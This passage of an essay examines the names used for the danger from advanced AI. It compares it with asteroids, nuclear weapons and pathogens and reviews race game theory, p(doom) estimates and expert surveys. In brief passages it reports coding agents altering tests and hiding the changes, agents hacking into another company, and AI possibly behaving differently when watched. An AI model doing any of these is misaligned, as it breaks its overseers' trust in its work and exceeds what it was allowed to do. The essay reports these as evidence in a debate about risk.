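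That statement does not depend on the second premise. Neither does the demand for an immediate halt in *Stop AI Now*, an essay by a former student of Yoshua Bengio. The essay compares AI to a runaway train heading into fog. It concedes that there may be no cliff ahead, but argues that if there is one, the driver will not see it in time unless the train is going very slowly. People can thus demand a halt without claiming that catastrophe is the expected result.

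People can also name the thing that is coming without taking a position on its effects. Someone who thinks an asteroid will miss can still call it "the asteroid". The equivalent for AI is "superintelligence", which LeCun and Soares could both use. But the word does not name the danger, because people who are hopeful about AI also use it for a machine that would cure diseases.

### Whether "risk" is neutral

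Strictly speaking, the word "risk" commits a speaker only to a probability of harm above zero. Supporters of the word might say that it commits nobody to anything, but people who are certain that AI could never escape human control concede that it might when they use the name. People who expect extinction may concede more, if their listeners take "risk" to mean that the harm is unlikely.

A commenter on Soares's post worried that people are so often urged to care about some very unlikely event because it would be terrible that they have learned to ignore such appeals. Philosophers call this kind of appeal a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. The commenter had read many online remarks by critics of the effective altruism movement and found that they commonly took its whole case about AI to be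 a Pascal's mugging. This is one reader's impression, and it does not show that the word "risk" caused the misunderstanding. But anyone who wants to avoid being misunderstood this way has a reason to choose a stronger word.

"Risk" may also suggest the wrong kind of response. In the same discussion, one participant suggested that the race to build superintelligence was unacceptable "by any normal standards of risk management". Another, who also wished that people would stop, thought the phrase was out of place. This participant wrote that there is no normal standard of risk management for the future of humanity, and that invoking one would have been just as silly when Britain or the United States was debating whether to enter the Second World War. Calling the risk "grave" does not help, because a grave risk still sounds like something for a company's risk managers.

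"Risk" is not neutral, but it leaves more room for disagreement than a name that assumes the outcome. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 90% can say so, and a sceptic can give a lower number. If the agreed name were "the coming extinction", the sceptic would have to dispute the name before discussing anything else.

Astronomers describe an object at level 6 of the Torino scale as a "serious but still uncertain threat". "Threat" sounds stronger than "risk" but does not mean that anyone expects a collision. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% could speak of an "AI threat" as honestly as people who put it at 90%. But to security specialists "threat" implies intent, and Tegmark expects that a superintelligence would most likely kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

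## How a danger people build differs from an asteroid

Even an asteroid that is certain to hit differs from superintelligence because nobody builds asteroids. An asteroid also follows a path that astronomers can calculate and brings no benefits, and the people who track it gain nothing from its arrival. Some of these differences affect what people should call the danger from advanced AI, while others affect only how they should respond to it.

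### The option not to build

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a reply on the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. Their article, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They asked whether the heads of AI companies who had signed the statement really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, those executives should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This demand can be made of the executives because their companies build the systems in question, whereas astronomers who warn of an asteroid did not make it.

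The three critics suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off, and concluded that other harms were more urgent. A signatory could agree that it was some way off and still deny that other harms were more urgent, since a town may need to start building a sea wall decades before a flood.

People sometimes hold back from developing a valuable technology, though many assume that somebody will always build it sooner or later. Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement among them, and a scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies. Grace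 also pointed out that people all over the world avoid eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain by it. Similarly, people would need no treaty to avoid building a machine if they understood that it was likely to kill them.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) describes another case. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which human immune systems might fail to recognize. Many of them then published a joint warning and abandoned the work. This shows that researchers can give up a dangerous project before it succeeds, but they had been driven by curiosity, so stopping cost them little money. Nuclear power and fracking, also on Grace's list, are closer to AI because stopping them would cost more, and caution has only slowed them.

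Because people can choose not to build superintelligence, it matters that the phrase "superintelligence is coming" leaves out the companies trying to build it, whereas "an asteroid is coming" leaves out nobody. "AI risk" also omits the companies, though a full sentence about risk can name who is taking it. When TIME asked Tegmark which ethical question people still had to face, he asked how a few unelected technology leaders could ethically "take such great risks on behalf of the rest of humanity". His question fits Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger.

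### Why a chosen course can be hard to leave

Humanity can control a danger collectively without any one person or company controlling it. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares, in a talk at Harvard in March 2026, presented AI as an oncoming train. People build and drive trains, but that does little to help someone standing on the track. Soares still thought humanity had time to act. He complained that readers took the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to mean that humanity was doomed, although it starts with "If".

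AI companies and governments often say they cannot stop because their rivals would overtake them. Grace tested this argument with three simple games. In each, two players decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the suicide race, if either player builds, both lose their ten units. In a mixture of the two, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise works like the arms race. The table shows what one player gains or loses on average.

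| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Each player does better by building in the arms race, whatever the other does, and by not building in the suicide race. In the mixed game, each does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other don't build and stay at 0, while two players who don't trust each other build and end up at −6.

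More generally, if the chance of destruction is p, a player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p, which is more than 0 if p is below 45%. If the other player is already building, joining in gives −1 − 10p, which is better than −10 if p is below 90%. So if both players think the chance of destruction is 60%, each would prefer that nobody built, yet each will build if it expects the other to.

Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and extinction is surely worse than losing everything to a rival. If a player counts extinction as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone makes sense only when the chance of destruction is below about 8%, but joining a rival who is already building still makes sense up to 90%. The 90% limit stays the same because, in this game, staying out does not prevent the catastrophe once a rival is building. A company can therefore think the race is reckless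 and still see no advantage in dropping out.

The game leaves out anything a player could do to make the rival's machine safer. Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work helps the other. In one example, unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival cared only about speed. The best response was still to put everything into safety, because making the rival safer helped the player more than a better chance of winning.

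People also disagree about whether there is a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a commission of the United States Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches humans at most mental work. They think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. The country that raced could be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of what it built. Tegmark made the last point in 2023, when he called the contest a "suicide race whose only winner is 'it'".

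Competition makes a remedy harder to find, because one company's restraint may achieve little. Soares nevertheless considers superintelligence easier to stop than the spread of nuclear weapons, since developers depend on advanced chips with fragile supply chains. Competition matters much less to the choice of name. Superintelligence is still something people build, even if a company builds it because its rivals are doing so, and a name that compares the result to a natural disaster would hide this.

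### What more observation can settle

Before astronomers began Spaceguard, a search for large asteroids, the estimated chance of an extinction-level impact was about one in 200 million a year. They now know it is less than one in 15 billion, according to Big Think. The asteroids' orbits stayed the same, and the estimate fell because astronomers found out where the asteroids were, as it did on a smaller scale with 2024 YR4.

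Nobody has a theory that would allow a similar calculation for superintelligence. Soares told his Harvard audience that "we have no idea what's going on inside" AI systems, and that research on looking inside them is too slow to keep up. He said that coding agents, which write and repair programs, sometimes alter a test instead of fixing the program that fails it. If the user complains, the agent apologizes but may then alter the test again and hide the change better. Users discovered this by using the agents, but nobody can test a superintelligence before somebody builds one. An AI, unlike an asteroid, may also behave differently when people are watching.

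Even scientists with a good theory can make terrible mistakes about something new. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion equal to six million tons of TNT and got fifteen million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such a bomb could not set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which would have ended almost all life on Earth. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not the nitrogen.

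Tegmark answers the complaint about prediction with the example of the West African black rhino. Humans wiped it out without hating rhinos, because they were cleverer and had other plans for its habitat and horns. No rhino could have predicted how this would happen, and he argues that people may likewise be unable to say how a superintelligence would kill them and still have good reason to expect that it would. But being less intelligent than another species isn't enough to doom one, since there are hundreds of millions of dogs. The prediction depends on the superintelligence having goals that conflict with human survival, which is the point in dispute. An astronomer can predict an asteroid impact without making such a contested assumption.

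This difference supports "risk" or "danger" over any name that treats the outcome as known, but it does not support delay. Astronomers can wait for another clear night to learn whether an asteroid will miss, whereas waiting to see what a superintelligence does means letting somebody build it.

### Benefits and trade-offs

An asteroid has almost no benefits to weigh against the damage, although the characters in *Don't Look Up* argue about leaving theirs alone because it is valuable. By contrast, the historian Michael Bess mentions AI's "tantalizing benefits" even though he lists it with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as one of four dangers to the planet. Tegmark hopes for benefits that include an end to disease and poverty.

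The word "risk" suggests a possible gain, so it invites people to ask whether AI is worth it, a question nobody asks about an asteroid. Officials often talk of balancing risks and opportunities, much as the White House did in 2016. Nielsen, a scientist who has written a textbook on neural networks, considers this a fair question "as far as it goes", but he finds that it is often a platitude people say to sound wise before doing what they were going to do anyway. He recalls that the inventors of asbestos products, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT all meant to help humanity. Critics failed at first because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute.

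Nielsen's deeper objection is that people cannot always get the benefits of knowledge without the harms. Doctors who use modified viruses to deliver gene therapy want those viruses to evade the patient's immune system. Someone trying to cause a pandemic would also want a virus that evades the immune system. Nielsen thinks any deep enough understanding of nature can be used both to help and to harm people, and that a superintelligence would produce a great deal of it very quickly.

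He also asks who bears the losses when a product causes harm. When a plane crashes, the airline and the manufacturer lose customers and money, so they have good reason to invest in safety. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that appears decades later or falls on people who never bought the product. If AI companies receive most of the profits while everybody shares the chance of extinction, the companies may choose a balance between profit and risk that suits only them.

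Even among ordinary people, whether the risk seems worth taking depends on the person. Suppose a superintelligence had an 80% chance of curing every disease and a 20% chance of killing everyone. A dying man might accept those odds, while a healthy young mother would probably be horrified. Grace noticed a similar difference among people who work on AI. Delaying the technology by some decades would hardly matter to future generations, but people alive today could die just before the cures arrive.

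Soares would reject a choice between keeping all AI and stopping all of it, because he wants to keep self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots and stop only superintelligence. If he is right that people can separate them, a politician who defends superintelligence by citing better cancer scans is citing a benefit that people could have without it. The problem with "AI risk" is then the word "AI", which covers both the scanner and superintelligence. "Risk" seems fair, because even people who want to stop superintelligence can admit that it might do enormous good. Calling it an asteroid would rule out that possibility in advance.

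### Who does the assessing

Many of the people who assess AI work for the companies that build it, whereas astronomers earn nothing from an asteroid impact. Tegmark observed that most AI researchers, including those who study safety and ethics, receive money from large technology companies, directly or through nonprofits that technology philanthropists support. He quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But he also thought there were more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of fearing something one has never experienced.

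Tegmark was explaining why experts might play the danger down, whereas Lazar and colleagues suspected company leaders of playing it up. They pointed out that the executives who warned of extinction had also proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position, and compared these executives to people who sell fire and want to be "trusted as the firefighters". The same financial interest can explain a reassuring statement or an alarming one. It is a reason to check what a company says, but it doesn't show whether the company is overstating or understating the danger.

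Nielsen thinks such explanations are "too glib". Many people who fear extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and sceptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He believes most of the disagreement is sincere. In his later essay, though, he describes how money can influence honest people. Companies hire researchers to make AI systems more controllable, which customers want anyway, and these researchers often come to see loss of control as the main threat. Nielsen worries more about what people could do with a superintelligence that obeys them.

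Astronomers have some stake in public concern about asteroids, because it helps pay for telescopes. But they publish their observations, so a rival in another country can check their work by recalculating the orbit. Outsiders cannot do the same for an AI system that a company has not released. This is a strong reason to have independent assessors, but it has little bearing on which name is accurate, because the size of the danger does not depend on who measures it. Companies also do not always prefer the mildest word, since the heads of three of them signed a statement about extinction.

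### Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to advanced AI than asteroids are, because people chose to build them and competed to do so. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works commonly mention that both technologies began with scientific breakthroughs, can serve peaceful or military purposes, and could do harm on a global scale.

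Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons also find many differences. A nuclear weapon is only a weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, so most of these scholars do not regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the bomb could do, but people still disagree about what AI can do. Inspectors can look for uranium, which is rare and radioactive. Some researchers want to control advanced chips in the same way, but chips are harder to detect, and a finished AI model is a file that people can copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls the speed at which AI can spread the key difference. Nuclear weapons also have no goals of their own for people to worry about.

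Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful even where the two differ. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments that want a treaty on AI can learn from this even if they don't believe AI resembles a bomb.

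Engineered pathogens resemble AI more closely in cost and spread. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports the argument that producing a deadly germ through genetic engineering could be far cheaper than producing atomic energy, and just as catastrophic. Pathogens copy themselves, as software can, and the research behind them has medical benefits. Safeguards are fragile in both cases. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model of genetics, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. They warned that further training might undo this precaution, and Nielsen is nearly certain that it would.

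The danger from AI differs from a pandemic because a pathogen does not make plans, and doctors have long experience with vaccines and quarantine. With AI, the dangerous thing may also be the product that companies are trying to sell, which is not true of a pandemic.

Some writers look to history for examples of a danger that pursues goals. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, compares superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru. A better example in the essay is the British East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. Like an AI system, it began with a narrow commercial purpose and gained power as others came to depend on it. But the essay collects cases in which the stronger side took over, so it cannot show how often this happens.

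For other dangers of their own making, such as nuclear weapons and pathogens, people have one word for the thing, such as "pathogen", and another for the disaster, such as "pandemic". They can then speak of the risk of a pandemic without suggesting that it is either unlikely or certain. The 2023 statement on extinction follows this pattern in giving "pandemics and nuclear war" as examples of risks. For AI, people have "superintelligence" for the thing but no settled word for the disaster. "Loss of control", the danger that Rendall and colleagues consider new, comes close, but it would not cover an obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands, which is nearer to what Nielsen fears most.

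## Whether the danger can be given a probability

People can speak of the risk of a pandemic partly because past pandemics give them some idea of how likely the next one is. Some critics of the term "AI risk" think the word "risk" understates how likely catastrophe is, while others think nobody can give a sound probability for it.

### Extinction as "the expected outcome"

MIRI holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". "Expected" here means most likely, not an average as in probability theory. Soares, MIRI's president, calls everyone dying "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

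MIRI's leaders also put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. This is a slightly different claim, because it does not assume that anybody succeeds in building superintelligence. To reach 90%, MIRI has to be nearly sure both that the companies will succeed and that everyone will then die, since even 95% for each gives just over 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

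The number expresses MIRI's confidence in an argument and was not calculated from data. Much of that confidence comes from two claims about how engineers work. The first is that developers would have to both choose a safe goal for a superintelligence and instill it, and MIRI thinks they are so far from being able to instill one that its wording hardly matters yet. The second is that engineers normally make things safe by letting them fail and fixing them, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to fix it.

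In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the version of this case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They object that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence cannot be tested on anything that exists. They also doubt that there will be a single moment when AI goes from harmless to unstoppable. They point out that Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to conquer the world, and suggest that AI systems may spend a long time in that middle range while engineers correct their faults.

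Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly said in Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. One reader of Barnett and colleagues replied that an argument can be sound without an experiment, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That seems right, but an untested argument justifies worry more than it justifies 90% confidence. If an argument has five steps and each has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 59%. A defender of MIRI could answer that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

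Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The following summer, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The agents were not trying to kill anybody. MIRI can cite them as examples of systems that push through any obstacle to a goal. Barnett and colleagues can point out that they had already listed reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, among the most plausible future dangers.

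### Three ways to arrive at a number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against all such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can in principle give a probability to something that has never happened. But they object to governments relying on these probabilities, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

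**Past frequency.** Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Their estimates may vary by about 20% depending on which records they use, which is accurate enough for setting a premium. Political forecasters have looser comparisons. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, they could compare the situation to failed negotiations or to countries withdrawing from international agreements. People have proposed comparing extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Tegmark's example of the black rhino may show that a more intelligent species can wipe out another, but not how often this happens.

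In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has a causal model of what the suspect is doing. He has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, so the only thing left to chance is which bust holds it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that asteroids are an exception among dangers to humanity because scientists can estimate the probability of a catastrophic impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The frequency of impacts above that energy gives the probability of catastrophe. The method works because an asteroid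 is a purely physical system, whereas the danger from AI depends on inventions and on what governments do, and nobody has equations for either.

Some people have built models for AI anyway. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a prize contest, estimates the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when the separate steps are so uncertain. Suppose 60% of the plausible assumptions give a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other 40% give a 36% chance. The average is 15%, although no set of assumptions gives that answer. An analyst who wants the expected loss still needs the 15%, but better research could change it a great deal because the assumptions give such different answers.

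**Subjective judgement.** Without good records or a good theory, a forecaster can only offer an informed guess. Narayanan and Kapoor examined what they considered the best exercise in such guessing, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found the same speculation that anyone might offer in casual conversation.

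Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best forecasters' ordinary records cannot reveal whether they exaggerate very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two differ only on events whose true chance is under 1%, and luck on other events affects their scores far more than this difference does. By a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better.

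The problem is easier to handle if testers choose the questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her estimates are probably too high, because if they were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99 to the power of 300). But her skill at judging dam failures and royal abdications may not carry over to superintelligence, and testers can't find out whether it does by asking her more questions about other subjects.

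Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the figures might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. That may be a fair rule for making laws, but it is a one-sided way to estimate a probability.

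### Whether governments can do without one

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that subjective forecasts are useful for other decisions about events with few precedents. Hickman works for Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts. In December 2021 its users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

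Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example, since they agree that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Nuclear war is a closer comparison. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and Hickman quotes the nuclear expert James Acton, who compared forecasting their use to predicting a modern American election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still thought it worth trying. A government deciding how far to provoke a nuclear power relies on some judgement of the odds, even if nobody writes it down.

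Hickman also pointed out that critics of numerical estimates make estimates in words, such as when Narayanan and Kapoor write about policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". People understand such words very differently, as a researcher found by asking 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant. Numbers do not guarantee understanding either. Lina Khan, then head of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before they called themselves optimists.

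Specialists can also make mistakes with small probabilities. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the danger at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate of the danger to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand already implies a probability of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The mistake does not damage Hickman's argument, and readers can find it only because the sceptic's beliefs are given as numbers rather than as words like "remote" and "unlikely".

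Refusing to give a number is also different from giving zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to ignore the danger. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the danger were negligible. They reject restrictions on developing AI because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. A reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase the danger if nobody can estimate it. The reader also thought that policies should do some good whether the danger is high or low.

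Governments often need to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a safety rule costs as much as a country would pay to save 10,000 lives, and would remove a tenth of the chance that AI kills all eight billion people. The rule is worth having if that chance is above one in 80,000 (10,000 ÷ 800 million). An estimate as wide as "between 0.1% and 30%" is enough to justify the rule, because even 0.1% is well above that threshold.

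Narayanan and Kapoor would call this a Pascal's wager, an argument in which the stakes are so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. They have a point, since the same calculation would support very harsh measures based on a guess. The argument also depends on the rule making people safer. Supporters of a rule that might drive research into secrecy, or to a more reckless country, need some reason to think it would help, and a higher p(doom) is not such a reason.

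People can still call the danger a "risk". By Knight's definition it would count as uncertainty, but in everyday English something can be a risk without having a known probability. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word throughout their essay. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", but they praise it as "admirably blunt" because it contains no figures.

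### What a single p(doom) hides

A p(doom) combines at least two probabilities. If we leave aside catastrophes caused by weaker AI, it is

p(doom) = chance that somebody builds superintelligence × chance that it then kills everyone

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody builds it and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. Each has a p(doom) of 45%.

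| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence and everyone dies | 45% | 45% |
| Somebody builds it and people survive | 5% | 45% |
| Nobody builds it | 50% | 10% |

A ban would deprive Anna of almost nothing she expects to gain, because she sees only a 5% chance that superintelligence is built and people survive it. Ben thinks a good outcome is as likely as extinction, so he would give up much more. He may still want a ban, since the harm of extinction outweighs the benefit of cures for diseases.

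They should also disagree about where to spend money. If a treaty cut the chance of building superintelligence by 40 percentage points, Anna's p(doom) would fall to 9% (0.1 × 0.9) and Ben's to 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If research instead cut the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone by 40 points, Anna's would fall to 25% and Ben's to 9%. This contrast depends on how the measures work, because halving either chance would lower both people's p(doom) to 22.5%.

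Anna's figure of 45% would mislead a company that is deciding whether to build superintelligence. She sees a 55% chance that people avoid extinction, but 50 of those 55 points come from the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, which the company would remove by building it. She should tell the company 90%, the chance of extinction if someone does build it. For the same reason, nobody can compare MIRI's conditional claim directly with somebody else's overall p(doom).

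A p(doom) also includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid to explain why this is a problem. If astronomers were certain that a mission would deflect the asteroid, they could put the chance of impact near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that number. Astronomers avoid the problem by calculating the chance of impact as if nobody intervened. Climate scientists can do much the same by assuming that people go on burning fuel as usual. AI has no obvious baseline of this kind, because the danger arises only if people build the systems, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway in order to sell them.

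Probabilities can be useful here if forecasters state their assumptions, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts there gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the largest economies to stay about the same. The unconditional forecast alone would not have shown the experts' concern about rapid progress.

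### What experts answer when asked

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the survey's questions, which was how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered.

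AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median answer to this question rose from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

| People asked | Outcome | Median | Spread or mean |
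|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0 to 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
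| Audience of a Harvard event on the danger | The same, with the word "unimpeded" added | About 50% | Mean 50.5% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend, so its answers are weak evidence of what experts think. The answers may also be higher because the added word meant people had to ignore efforts to slow AI down. Aaron Scher of MIRI added a similar condition in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), where he described the researchers' median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers had not been told to assume that people keep building it, and their 10% included futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

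In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take its survey. Only about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind. Grace, who has led all four of the AI Impacts surveys, writes in its *FAQ* that some people have a low opinion of the method because they misunderstand it. Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe, and they may not be good at forecasting. In the same survey, their answers shifted by 56 years with the wording. They gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

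The newest surveys are smaller. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes one in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the probability between 60% and 80%, and others thought it was low. A third group said that people know far too little to estimate it, an answer that a survey reporting only a median would leave out.

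Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible, another 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. The researchers answered in words rather than percentages, and someone could call either a 2% or a 60% chance plausible, so nobody can turn their answers into a p(doom).

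Questions also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about one that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, which could leave seven billion survivors, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Individual p(doom) figures, which range from below 0.01% to 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), are hard to compare because they also differ in what they count as doom.

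One person's figures can also vary. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting to governments a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but saying in April 2024 that he actually put the existential threat above 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

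### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements but, despite the paper's title, did not ask for probabilities.

Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

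The clusters differ mainly over what would happen after somebody built a very capable AI, which is the second probability in p(doom). Field's respondents also disagreed about the first, which is whether somebody will build one. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, though safety researchers were more inclined to think so. Two experts could therefore both give a p(doom) of 1%, one because he thinks superintelligence would be obedient and the other because he thinks nobody will manage to build it. If somebody did build it, the second might raise his estimate sharply, while the first would see no reason to change his.

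Field found that the least worried experts were often the least familiar with AI safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% believed that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity with the research. When he gave his respondents short texts to read, their opinions barely changed. His sample was also small, with a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which he did the work.

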